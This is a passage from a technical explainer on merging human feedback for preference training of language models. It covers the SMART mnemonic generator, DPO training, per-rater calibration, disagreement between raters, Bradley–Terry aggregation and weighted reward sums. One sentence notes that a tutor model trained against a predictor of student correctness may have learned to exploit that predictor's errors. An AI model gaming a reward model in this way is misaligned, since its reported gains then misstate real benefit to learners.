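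The votes are equally probable whichever mnemonic is better, so they don't help to decide. The attempts are about 3.2 times as probable if A is better, which gives A a 76% chance of being better. If A also has ratings that are twice as probable if it is better, the two factors multiply to 6.4 and the chance rises to 86%. The full model does this calculation for every possible value of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ while also estimating the slopes. A missing signal contributes no factor, so the model can choose a winner even for a pair without votes.

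Multiplying the factors assumes that ratings and attempts are independent once the effectiveness is known. But in the flashcard app, the same student provides both the rating and the attempts. If she already half knew the word, she might both rate the mnemonic generously and learn the word quickly. The model would count this as two separate pieces of evidence for the mnemonic, and its estimate of the effectiveness would be too certain.

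### Training on the merged winners

The team trained the fine-tuned model on pairs of mnemonics, where the winner was the one with the higher average effectiveness. They used five passes and a $\beta$ of 0.1.

Reducing two scores to a winner and a loser discards the size of the gap, so a pair with scores of 0.51 and 0.50 counts the same in training as one with 0.9 and 0.2. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics tutor on merged scores between 0 and 1. They formed a pair only if the two scores differed by more than 0.1, which removed many doubtful labels but left enough data for training.

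To test SMART, the team had different versions of the model write mnemonics for 500 new words and asked GPT-4 which of two mnemonics was better. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and a version won only if GPT-4 chose its mnemonic both times.

| First version | Second version | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Original LLaMA-2, shown ten examples | 76% | 13% | 11% |
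| Fine-tuned, then DPO on all merged winners | Fine-tuned only | 29% | 53% | 18% |
| DPO on merged winners | DPO on vote winners, same pairs | 19% | 60% | 21% |
| DPO on merged winners, with extra pairs | DPO on vote winners only | 28% | 54% | 18% |

Fine-tuning on the website's mnemonics made by far the largest difference, and DPO added a smaller improvement.

The third comparison tests whether merged winners lower quality as rated by a judge comparing pairs, since the vote-trained model had learned from that kind of judgement. GPT-4 found no clear difference. Allowing for chance across 500 words, the result is consistent with merged winners being anywhere from about 7 percentage points worse to about 4 points better.

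It was also a mild test. When the team kept only pairs with at least three votes, as it usually did, the winner by merged score was almost always the winner by votes. To create some disagreement, the team added pairs with only two votes and made the merged scores noisier by using a random part of the sampler's output. The winners still differed on only 20% of pairs.

In the last comparison, the vote-trained model learned from 348 pairs with a clear vote winner. The merged model learned from those pairs plus 117 with tied votes and 12 with no vote label. The merged model's lead of 10 percentage points is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16 points.

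### More data or better labels

The extra pairs increased the training set by 37%, so the lead may come partly from having more data. The developers could have tested this by training another model on the same 129 extra pairs with winners picked by coin toss. They did check the tie-breaks directly, using GPT-4 to judge pairs where the students' vote was tied. It preferred the Bayesian winner 40% of the time and the loser 29% of the time, and called 31% equal. If these were the 117 pairs added to training, that is about 47 wins to 34, and coin tosses would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The tie-breaks were probably somewhat better than chance, but this check doesn't establish that.

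The team also compared each version with the fine-tuned model that had no DPO training. In the experiment on identical pairs, the model trained on merged winners won 22% of the time and lost 20%, so it was hardly better than the model without DPO. The full model, with the extra pairs, won 29% and lost 18%. Merged winners showed a clear benefit only when they came with extra pairs. The weak result on identical pairs may reflect the noise that the team had added to those labels. The team also trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs could account for a few points.

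More pairs do not always help, however. When Chen and colleagues added closely matched pairs to ordinary DPO in translation and summarization experiments, labelling one output in each pair as the winner, performance fell. If raters would split evenly on two outputs, the best policy under DPO keeps the starting model's odds between them, so such pairs hold the policy close to where it started. The translation labels rested on tiny differences in one automatic quality measure, whereas SMART's tie-breaks used ratings and attempts that the votes did not contain. This could explain why SMART gained from its tied pairs.

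Developers can also train on ties without breaking them. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with formulas that give ties a probability, including Davidson's. Training then pushes the rewards of two outputs apart when one is clearly better and pulls them together when they tie. Models trained this way on clear and tied pairs did about as well as ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the starting model. Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs tended to reward one output of a closely matched pair much more than the other. For SMART, keeping ties would have avoided false winners but lost whatever the ratings and attempts showed about those pairs.

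Research outside language models suggests that the benefit of merging signals depends on the task. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, for agents learning tasks such as making a virtual animal run. They trained a reward model on each kind and averaged the models' outputs. In one running task, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback and clearly better than a typical one. In a walking task, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse.

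### What GPT-4's verdicts can show

All of these tests rely on GPT-4's judgments of quality. GPT-4 agreed with the website's users on 80% of 200 pairs, but the team had picked pairs with very large differences in estimated quality. SMART's own outputs were harder to judge. When students' votes had a clear winner, GPT-4 chose the same mnemonic 51% of the time, chose the other 26% of the time and rated the rest equal. Excluding those ties, it agreed with the students on about two pairs in three.

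No students studied with mnemonics from the final SMART model, so it is unknown whether the merged score made them easier to learn from. This gap is common in research on educational models. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutors and found that 77 evaluated teaching quality, but only 34 measured a result for the learner or the task.

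Scarlatos and colleagues went further than SMART by testing for correct answers, but they used simulated students. A second model predicted whether a student would respond correctly to the tutor's next message, and training the tutor raised the predicted rate of correct responses from 47% to 65%. The same model had supplied part of the training signal, so the tutor may have learned to exploit its errors, which were common. Given one correct and one incorrect response, the predictor ranked the correct one as more likely only 76% of the time.

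### Students without parameters, slopes without a sign

*A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* calls its model hierarchical. Hierarchical models usually estimate parameters for individuals or groups together with the distribution those parameters come from, which makes partial pooling possible. SMART's model has no parameters for individual students, and its priors on effectiveness are fixed in advance.

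As a result, the model treats an attempt by a quick learner and one by a slow learner as the same evidence, so it cannot correct for a mnemonic that happened to go to quicker learners. Word difficulty largely cancels out because both mnemonics in a pair are for the same word.

The formulas also don't require higher effectiveness to mean better. The worked example could instead use a slope of −2 and an intercept of 1 for votes, and a slope of −2 and an intercept of 1.5 for learning, with an effectiveness of 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B. The model would still predict 44% of votes for A and an average of 1.4 attempts with it, but B would have the higher score and become the preferred output for DPO. Both versions fit the data equally well, and the priors on the slopes don't favour positive values.

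The overall direction of SMART's scores seems right. Even in the noisier experiment, the merged winner matched the vote winner for 80% of pairs, while reversed scores would have matched only about 20%. This doesn't show that the direction is right for each signal. The students produced nearly three times as many votes as learning records, so the effectiveness scores probably follow the votes closely. If students in this sample needed slightly more attempts with the mnemonics they liked, the slope for learning could be negative, and the model would count fast learning against a mnemonic. If votes and attempts were unrelated, the slope would be close to zero and attempts would hardly affect the winner.

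A test on new data is also a reason for caution about the learning part. The team fitted the model to 80% of the feedback and used it to predict the rest. The model predicted new votes and ratings about as well as those it had seen, but it predicted new attempts significantly worse than those it had seen.

### Adding skill and positive slopes

Planorama's developers faced a similar problem when they wanted to combine accuracy and speed into one measure of how helpful a plan is. A strong user may succeed with a bad plan and a weak user may fail with a good one. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions together. In their model, an item $i$ is a question combined with one of its plans. Each item has a difficulty $d_i$ and each user $j$ has a skill $u_j$.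 The chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(g_i^{\text{acc}}\,(u_j - d_i^{\text{acc}})\big), \qquad d_i^{\text{acc}} = m\,d_i + b, \quad m > 0$$

The number $g_i^{\text{acc}}$, called discriminability, sets how much skill matters for that item. For users who answered correctly, the logarithm of the time $t$ follows a bell curve:

$$\log t \sim \text{Normal}\big(\mu_0 + g_i^{\text{time}}\,(d_i^{\text{time}} - u_j),\ s\big)$$

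Here $\mu_0$ is the base level of the logarithm of the time and $s$ is the spread of the curve. The model calculates $d_i^{\text{time}}$ from the same difficulty $d_i$, using a positive slope and a separate intercept. It derives the two discriminability values from one shared number in the same way. It ignores the time of wrong answers, because a user who takes a long time to fail may have been confused by the plan or motivated by it to keep trying. Both plans for a question share that question's difficulty, so the plan with the lower $d_i$ is more helpful.

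Suppose two plans are equally helpful, with a difficulty of 0 and a discriminability of 1, but one goes to users with a skill of 1 and the other to users with a skill of −1. The first group will be right 73% of the time and the second 27%. Comparing these averages would make the first plan look far better. The item response model can attribute the gap to the users' skill because it also uses their results on other questions. Planorama recorded an average of about 35 attempts per user to follow a plan, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of skill. SMART had about 13 learning records per student, so a skill estimate would have been rougher but still possible.

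Keeping the slopes positive ensures that difficulty affects accuracy and time consistently. Without this constraint, the same plan could count as hard in the accuracy prediction and easy in the speed prediction, which would make its single difficulty score hard to interpret.

The formulas as printed leave the direction of the helpfulness scores ambiguous, because discriminability can be negative. Reversing the signs of skill, difficulty, discriminability and their intercepts together leaves every prediction unchanged. Balepur and colleagues resolved the direction by checking the results, in which plans with higher helpfulness scores had higher accuracy and shorter times.

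Removing user skill from the model made it fit the data noticeably worse. When the researchers fitted the model to the first 80% of each user's history and tested it on the rest, its fit worsened by only about 5% for accuracy but by about 75% for time. Response times are hard to predict in general, and SMART's attempt counts were similarly hard to predict. All five runs of the sampler ranked the same plan as more helpful in every pair, whereas SMART's runs sometimes gave different rankings.

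Correcting for users' skill did not change Planorama's main conclusion, since votes predicted helpfulness poorly even with plain averages of accuracy and time. But Planorama had eight or nine attempts per plan, so differences between users had some chance to even out. SMART had only one or two students per mnemonic, so the correction could help more there.

### What disappears in a single score

Planorama's score contains only accuracy and time. Because it leaves out votes, Balepur and colleagues could ask whether people prefer the plans that help them. SMART's score includes votes, so a high value could mean that a mnemonic was popular, effective or moderately good at both. The mnemonic that linked "obtuse" to "abuse" did badly on ratings and votes but well on learning, so a merged score places it in between, perhaps next to a harmless but mediocre mnemonic. A developer who wanted to exclude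 offensive mnemonics would need the separate signals.

Merging also sets how much each signal counts relative to the others, even if nobody chooses these weights. In the worked example, three extra attempts with B and none with A favour A by a factor of about 3.2. A four-vote lead for B would favour B by a factor of 3.1, almost exactly cancelling this. The relative weights follow from the fitted slopes, which depend on how many records of each kind the app happened to collect and how closely the signals were related, not on how much a teacher cares about learning compared with enjoyment.

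Scarlatos and colleagues made the exchange rate explicit. Their score for a tutor's message was

$$\text{score} = \lambda \times \text{predicted chance of a correct response} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{teaching quality}$$

where GPT-4o judged teaching quality on a scale that they converted to run from 0 to 1. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 by default. With that value, a message with 0.8 for the first term and 0.6 for the second scores 0.70, and one with 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.65, which is too close to form a training pair. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, the first message wins by 0.15. If it is 0.1, the second wins by the same amount. This is still a single number, but a developer can see the choice and change it.

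A Bayesian model with one latent score per output has particular trouble when dimensions conflict. SMART's developers could have asked raters about simplicity and imageability and added two more slopes and intercepts to their model. Suppose that most pairs look like A and B in the earlier table, where A has the simpler keyword and B the more vivid explanation. If effectiveness rises with simplicity, A must have the higher score, and the model can treat B's vividness only as noise or as a sign of lower quality. To represent both qualities as desirable, the model would need a separate latent score for each.

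## Modelling differences between raters

A single score per output also hides who gave the feedback. A rating of 3 out of 5 is praise from a student who rarely goes above 2, and a complaint from one who usually gives 5. SMART's model treats the two ratings alike. A hierarchical model of raters assumes instead that each person converts quality into scores in her own way:

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, r_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

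Here $s_{ji}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives to output $i$, and $r_i$ is the output's quality, for example as predicted by a reward model. The offset $\beta_j$ is the score she gives when $r_i$ is zero, so a generous rater has a high offset. The slope $\alpha_j$ is how many points she adds per unit of quality, and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is random error. The model assumes that all raters' offsets and slopes come from one population, whose average and spread are estimated from the data.

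### Pulling sparse data towards the average

A developer could ignore these differences and fit one line to everybody's scores, but that line may describe hardly anyone. Fitting a separate line for each rater works well for someone with hundreds of scores. With only six scores, the line may mostly reflect chance. Partial pooling combines the rater's own estimated slope $\hat\alpha_j$ with the population average $\bar\alpha$:

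$$\tilde\alpha_j = \omega_j\,\hat\alpha_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\bar\alpha$$

The best weight $\omega_j$ depends on two variances. The rater's own estimate misses her true slope by a sampling error with variance $V_j$. The population average misses it because people differ, and the variance of true slopes between raters is $\tau^2$. If the two errors are independent, the expected squared error of the combination is

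$$\omega_j^2\,V_j + (1-\omega_j)^2\,\tau^2$$

This is smallest where its derivative, $2\omega_j V_j - 2(1-\omega_j)\tau^2$, equals zero, which gives

$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

Suppose the variance between raters is 0.04 and the sampling variance for one rater's slope is 0.12. The weight on her own slope is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12), or 0.25. If her own slope is 1.6 and the average is 1.0, the pooled estimate is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.15. Its expected squared error is 0.03, compared with 0.12 for her own slope and 0.04 for the average. With nine times as many similar scores, her sampling variance would fall to about 0.013, the weight would rise to 0.75 and the estimate would be 1.45.

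Sampling variance depends on the range of quality a rater has seen as well as the number of scores she has given. It is high if she has seen only outputs of similar quality, because her scores then contain little information about how she responds to a change in quality.

The variance between raters, $\tau^2$, also has to be estimated from the data. Fitted slopes vary both because raters differ and because of sampling error, so a simple estimate of $\tau^2$ is the variance of the fitted slopes minus the average sampling variance. If the fitted slopes have a variance of 0.16 and the average sampling variance is 0.12, the estimate is 0.04. A negative result is treated as zero, and every rater then gets the average slope. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because the prior is estimated from the data.

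### Calibrating 1,394 raters

In *PEBS* (short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), Raj (2026) applied this method to PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to various language models and scored the replies from 0 to 100. Raj first trained a reward model on the participants' pooled preferences. Then, without changing the reward model, he fitted a line from its predictions to the scores of each of 1,394 raters with at least six scores, and pulled each line's slope and offset towards the population averages.

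To test the method, Raj repeatedly held back a fifth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size that gives large errors extra weight.

| Conversion from reward to score | Error, in points | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
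| Partial pooling | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

Partial pooling beat separate lines for 77% of raters, but on average it was only 0.4 points better. Its main advantage is that it needs less data. It beat the single line once a rater had five scores, while separate lines needed about twenty to match the single line. With around three scores, partial pooling did worse than the single line, so Raj recommends using the single line until a rater has five.

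Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Adjusting only offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for adjusting only slopes. The gain from offsets remained even when Raj shuffled the reward model's predictions so that they contained no information about the replies. The method was therefore mainly learning who scores generously, which gives little information about what kind of reply each person wants.

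In harder tests, the gain fell to 7.55% when Raj predicted each rater's later scores from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when he predicted scores for a conversation he had left out entirely. On the left-out conversation, a method that learns typical user profiles did better, at 8.13%. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. The risk is greatest for raters with few scores and an unusual way of scoring, because the method pulls them furthest towards the average. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters whenever extreme views matter to a decision.

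Demographic groups could not replace individual estimates. Raj compared the fitted slopes and offsets with raters' age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. Only the link between gender and offset was statistically reliable, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation.

PEBS reduced error by 9.66% on a second dataset, in which 100 people rated harm from 0 to 100. But on a dataset of five-point preferences the gain was 0.47%, while Raj's formula had predicted about 18%. He attributes the shortfall to the assumption that variation is bell-shaped, which fits short scales badly. SMART's 45 students gave about nine ratings each, so partial pooling might be feasible, but their five-point scale would need a model of ordered categories.

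### What a rater's scale can change

Giving each rater her own offset and positive slope does not change which of two outputs the model predicts she will prefer. The offset cancels when one predicted rating is subtracted from the other, leaving $\alpha_j(r_1 - r_2)$, which has the same sign as $r_1 - r_2$ because the slope $\alpha_j$ is positive. Suppose two mnemonics have rewards of 2 and 1. The model predicts that a rater with a slope of 10 and an offset of 50 will rate them 70 and 60. It predicts that a rater with a slope of 3 and an offset of 80 will rate them 86 and 83, so both raters should prefer the first mnemonic.

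Only a negative slope could reverse the order. After partial pooling, one of the 1,394 PRISM raters had a slightly negative slope, and the share of pairs predicted correctly was 68.34% with or without the individual adjustments. PEBS can therefore improve predictions of scores and preference strength, but it can't represent two people who want different things.

Scale differences matter again when a developer adds or averages raters' scores. If one rater gives two mnemonics 90 and 10, and another gives them 45 and 55, the averages are 67.5 and 32.5. The raters disagree about which mnemonic is better, and the one who uses more of the scale decides the result.

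The same thing can happen with one rater and several dimensions. In the earlier table of invented scores, simplicity and imageability add up to 1.1 for mnemonic A (0.9 + 0.2) and 1.3 for B (0.4 + 0.9). Suppose a rater reports simplicity as 20 plus 60 times its value, and imageability as 40 plus 20 times its value. She gives A 74 and 44, a total of 118, and B 44 and 58, a total of 102. She still ranks the two mnemonics the same way on each dimension, but A now has the higher total because she spreads out her simplicity scores more than her imageability scores.

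A developer could correct this by putting each rater's scores for each dimension on a common scale before adding them. But the correction may remove a real preference. A rater may spread out her simplicity scores because she cares more about simplicity or because she habitually uses the scale that way, and the developer cannot tell which from the scores alone.

To represent different tastes, a model needs a separate slope for each dimension. If a student gives simplicity twice as much weight as imageability in her overall judgement, A gets 2.0 and B gets 1.7. If the weights are reversed, A gets 1.3 and B gets 2.2. Partial pooling also works for these slopes, so a student with few votes would start near the average balance between the two dimensions and move away from it as her votes accumulated.

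### Keeping or resolving disagreement

How developers handle disagreement can also change the trained model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on an uncensored language model's replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies.

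Raters disagreed about the same reply in 85.3% of cases. This figure counts any difference, including one between "agree" and "strongly agree", so it overstates how often people held opposite views. Unexpectedly, 20.8% of the replies rated emotionally aware were also rated toxic, and 33.5% were also rated stereotypically biased.

To compare groups of raters, Ali and colleagues used a mixed model, which contains both effects shared by everyone in a group and random effects for individuals. For each dimension, the probability of a rating in category $k$ or lower is

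$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \sigma\big(c_k - (g_j + u_j + v_c)\big)$$

The cut points $c_k$ separate the ordered categories. The term $g_j$ is the sum of the effects of the participant's country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. The random effect $u_j$ is the participant's personal offset, and $v_c$ is an offset for the context, such as an instruction to the language model to answer with empathy. Personal offsets share one distribution, so the statistical model partially pools them, but it has no personal slopes.

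Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating (an odds ratio of 0.82). The paper's summary describes this as men rating replies 18% less toxic, but the 18% is a difference in odds, not in the ratings themselves. If half the women would give a toxicity rating above a certain level, the model predicts that about 45% of otherwise similar men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, so if 50% of white participants would rate it above a certain level, about 59% of otherwise similar Black participants would.

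People within each group that Ali and colleagues compared also disagreed with one another. Agreement on toxicity ratings within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Together with Raj's result, this suggests that training one model per demographic group would leave most of the disagreement in place.

The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models with DPO, using five ways of turning the toxicity ratings into training data. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' new answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from the untrained models.

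| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded to a category | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging did almost as well, even though it reduces each reply's ratings to one number, as majority voting does. The result is therefore better evidence against majority voting than for preserving every individual view. With about three raters and five categories, the most common rating may depend on two people or on a random tie-break, which could explain why majority voting did hardly better than using one rater's answer.

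The training sets also differed in size. One set kept all 5,475 ratings, while averaging and majority voting gave at most one label for each of the 1,761 replies. Requiring full agreement left only about 250 replies, so the poor result from that method may be due to a lack of data. Average toxicity is also a limited test, because a model can become less toxic as judged by GPT-4o-mini without serving people with minority views any better. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's judgements on 50 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time.

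In a further experiment, Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, comparing DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. DPO changed toxicity by −0.159 and emotional awareness by +0.084, while GRPO changed them by −0.020 and +0.029.

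This is weak evidence about the two methods in general. GRPO needs rewards for newly written answers, which no participant had rated, and the paper's formulas define rewards only for human ratings. The comparison within DPO is more informative. Training on toxicity alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, and adding the second dimension made that reduction about a third smaller. It also brought no clear gain in emotional awareness, which training on toxicity alone had already raised by 0.068.

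### What pooled votes conceal

Many datasets don't record who cast each vote, so the differences between raters can't be modelled. A rater's offset cancels when she compares two outputs, but differences in taste remain. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled votes ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average share of votes an output wins against the alternatives.

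This ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose 60 students rank three mnemonics A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. If every student votes on every pair, A gets 60% of the vote against each of the others. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The fitted reward is therefore higher for B than for A, although most students prefer A. Without C, which every student ranks below B, A would have the higher reward and the policy would learn to write A instead of B.

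Pooled votes can also understate strong preferences. If A's reward is higher by 2 for 60 students and B's is higher by 5 for the other 40, A gets about 53% of the votes under the Bradley–Terry formula, even though B's reward is higher by 0.8 on average across all 100. A student who feels strongly still has only one vote, so the fitted reward can differ from the average benefit to the students.

In other cases, no set of rewards fits the votes. If a third of students rank three mnemonics A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote. Each student's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three mnemonics the same reward and predicts even splits. SMART's students compared only one pair of mnemonics per word, so their votes could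 not form such a cycle.

Dong and colleagues show that making a reward model more detailed doesn't necessarily reduce its error. A less detailed model misses real differences between outputs it cannot distinguish, while a more detailed one has more comparisons to fit, and these may include cycles (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). They prove that the model's avoidable error is the sum of the errors from these two sources, and they extend the argument to DPO. In experiments on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest total error.

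### Other ways to represent disagreement

*Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early Bayesian method that tries to estimate how widely acceptable a text would be without modelling individual raters. It treats a few annotators as a sample of everyone who might judge the text. For each label, the method multiplies the share of annotators who chose it by the model's predicted probability for it, divides by the label's average probability across the model's predictions, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two of three annotators accept a reply, the model's probability of "acceptable" is 0.9, and its average over all replies is 0.6. The estimate then rises from 67% to 92%. Training moves the model's predictions towards these revised estimates.

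Wang and colleagues used the resulting scores to train models for emotional support conversations. Human judges estimated on a five-point scale how many people each reply would help. The average was 2.69 before this training, 2.76 after training on majority labels and 2.78 with the Bayesian method, a very small advantage over majority voting.

More recent work gives each output a variance as well as an average reward. In a standard Bradley–Terry model, a mnemonic that half the class loves and half hates can look the same as one that everybody finds mediocre. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use a model in which each output has a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$:

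$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below a given value. Votes alone cannot determine both the means and the standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves the predicted votes unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add labels that record whether each output passes a low and a high quality threshold.

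Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. An output with an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An output with chances of 69% and 50% also has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is 2, so raters disagree more about it.

Reward models with thresholds, trained on one multi-rater dataset, chose the better answer in 80% to 84% of benchmark pairs. A Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares scored 79%, one trained on majority labels 78%, and the variance model without thresholds 79%. But the threshold labels came from a separate reward model or from language-model judges, so some of the gain may come from this extra supervision, which the other models lacked, rather than from representing disagreement. The labels also reflect automatic judgements of quality, so the variances may not match how much people disagree.

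Developers can also sort raters into clusters and train one reward model per cluster. They can assign each rater to the model that best predicts her votes, refit the models and repeat. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) provides only slight evidence that clustering improves predictions. The study divided 21 raters of text summaries into two groups by learned descriptions of their preferences. The groups' models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of votes correctly, while one model trained on everybody predicted 52.1%. All three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the study didn't test whether a random division of the raters would have done as well.

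A fixed set of clusters may not suit a new rater. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, instead give a model a few of the new rater's past choices and have it predict her next one without further training. They assume each rater puts her own weights on the features of an output, like the two students who valued simplicity and imageability differently. They prove that a simple one-layer transformer can remain biased for some raters even with an unlimited number of their past choices, because it applies a fixed linear formula to a signal that isn't linear in the rater's weights.

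Sun and colleagues describe this as a basic limit of votes, but their proof covers only that simple architecture. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to one person's votes could recover her weights, given enough varied comparisons. Sun and colleagues corrected the bias in their model by adding response times. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response time gives some indication of strength, which a single vote does not. A flashcard app could easily record response times, though a student may also answer quickly because she isn't paying attention.

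### When disagreement is noise

None of these models alone can show why raters disagree. Asking raters the same question twice separates random error from stable differences. If a rater contradicts her earlier answers about as often as she contradicts other people, the disagreement is mostly noise. Partial pooling similarly separates the two when each question is asked only once, by subtracting the expected sampling error from the spread between raters.

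Even a stable difference between raters may reflect a habit of giving higher scores or, as Ghafouri and colleagues warned, a different understanding of the question, rather than different values. Raters' experience also differs. Older Berliners found the word for "son" easier to picture than younger ones did, which was neither a mistake nor a difference in values. An app could use this difference by showing each group a different mnemonic.

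Scale correction and averaging should usually be enough for narrow questions, such as whether a keyword is simpler than the word it teaches, but they are riskier for judgements about harm. If nine students are happy with the mnemonic linking "obtuse" to "abuse" and one finds it hurtful, the average rating would still look good. Partial pooling would treat part of her objection as chance if she had rated few other mnemonics. A developer could instead rank outputs by a low point in the estimated range of opinion, which penalizes divisive outputs. Fang and colleagues found that this improved the answers a reward model selected, as scored by a second reward model. The developer still has to decide whether one serious objection should outweigh nine mild approvals.

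## Adding up rewards: weights, scales and minimum standards

A developer who wants to keep preference dimensions apart can train one reward model for simplicity and another for imageability. Every mnemonic then has two rewards, but reinforcement learning maximizes a single number. Scalarization turns the rewards into that number, usually through a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_K r_K(x,y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad w_1 + \dots + w_K = 1$$

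Here $r_k$ is the reward on dimension $k$, and the weight vector sets how much each dimension counts. Each weight vector needs its own training run, unless the developer can change the balance after training.

### Weighted sums

In the earlier table of invented scores, mnemonic A has 0.9 for simplicity and 0.2 for imageability, B has 0.4 and 0.9, and C has 0.6 and 0.5. If $w$ is the weight on simplicity, their totals are

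$$R_A = 0.2 + 0.7w, \qquad R_B = 0.9 - 0.5w, \qquad R_C = 0.5 + 0.1w$$

A has the highest total when $w$ is above about 0.58, and B does when $w$ is below that. C never has the highest total, because it beats A only if $w$ is below 0.5 and B only if $w$ is above 0.67.

Yet C is Pareto-optimal, like A and B. Maximizing a sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal output, but some Pareto-optimal outputs can't be reached this way, whatever the weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) calls the solutions that positive weights can reach "supported".

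Whether losing C matters depends on whether the developer cares about average scores or individual mnemonics. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time has average scores of 0.65 and 0.55, which beat C on both dimensions, so a policy that always writes C is not Pareto-optimal on averages. But each student gets either A or B. Under the mixed policy, half the students get a mnemonic that is hard to picture, and the other half get one whose keyword is barely simpler than the word itself.

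The penalty for drifting from the starting model also affects the mixture. The derivation of DPO showed that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C equally often, the weights are equal and $\beta$ is 0.1. The total rewards $R$ are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.55, so B becomes $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as A or C. The best policy writes B about 58% of the time and A and C about 21% each. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it would write B more than 99.9% of the time.

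With $\beta$ at 0.1, changing the weights moves probability between A and B, but C's share always falls from a third to 23% or less.

### Other ways to combine scores

A developer can replace the sum with a different rule and get a different winner from the same scores.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 | B |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | C |
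| Product of the two scores | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.30 | B |
| Simplicity, if imageability is at least 0.5 | Excluded | 0.40 | 0.60 | C |

The rules differ in how far one quality can make up for another. Under a weighted sum, enough vividness can compensate for even the most obscure keyword. Under the lowest-score rule, extra vividness adds nothing while the keyword has the lower score. The product is a compromise, in which a score near zero ruins a mnemonic but a moderately low one does not. It can also be weighted by raising each score to an exponent. If the exponents for simplicity and imageability sum to one and the simplicity exponent is between about 0.59 and 0.69, C wins.

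These rules require stronger assumptions about the scores than a weighted sum does. Ranking by the lower of two scores makes sense only if 0.5 for simplicity is as good as 0.5 for imageability. Ranking by product depends on where zero is on each scale. Adding 1 to every imageability score leaves the ranking by weighted sum unchanged, but A then has the highest product, at 1.08, compared with 0.76 for B and 0.90 for C.

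A developer also has to apply a non-linear rule to each output before averaging. The half-and-half policy has average rewards of 0.65 and 0.55, and the lower of these is better than C's 0.5. Taking the lower reward for each mnemonic first gives 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, an average of only 0.3.

### Constraints and multipliers

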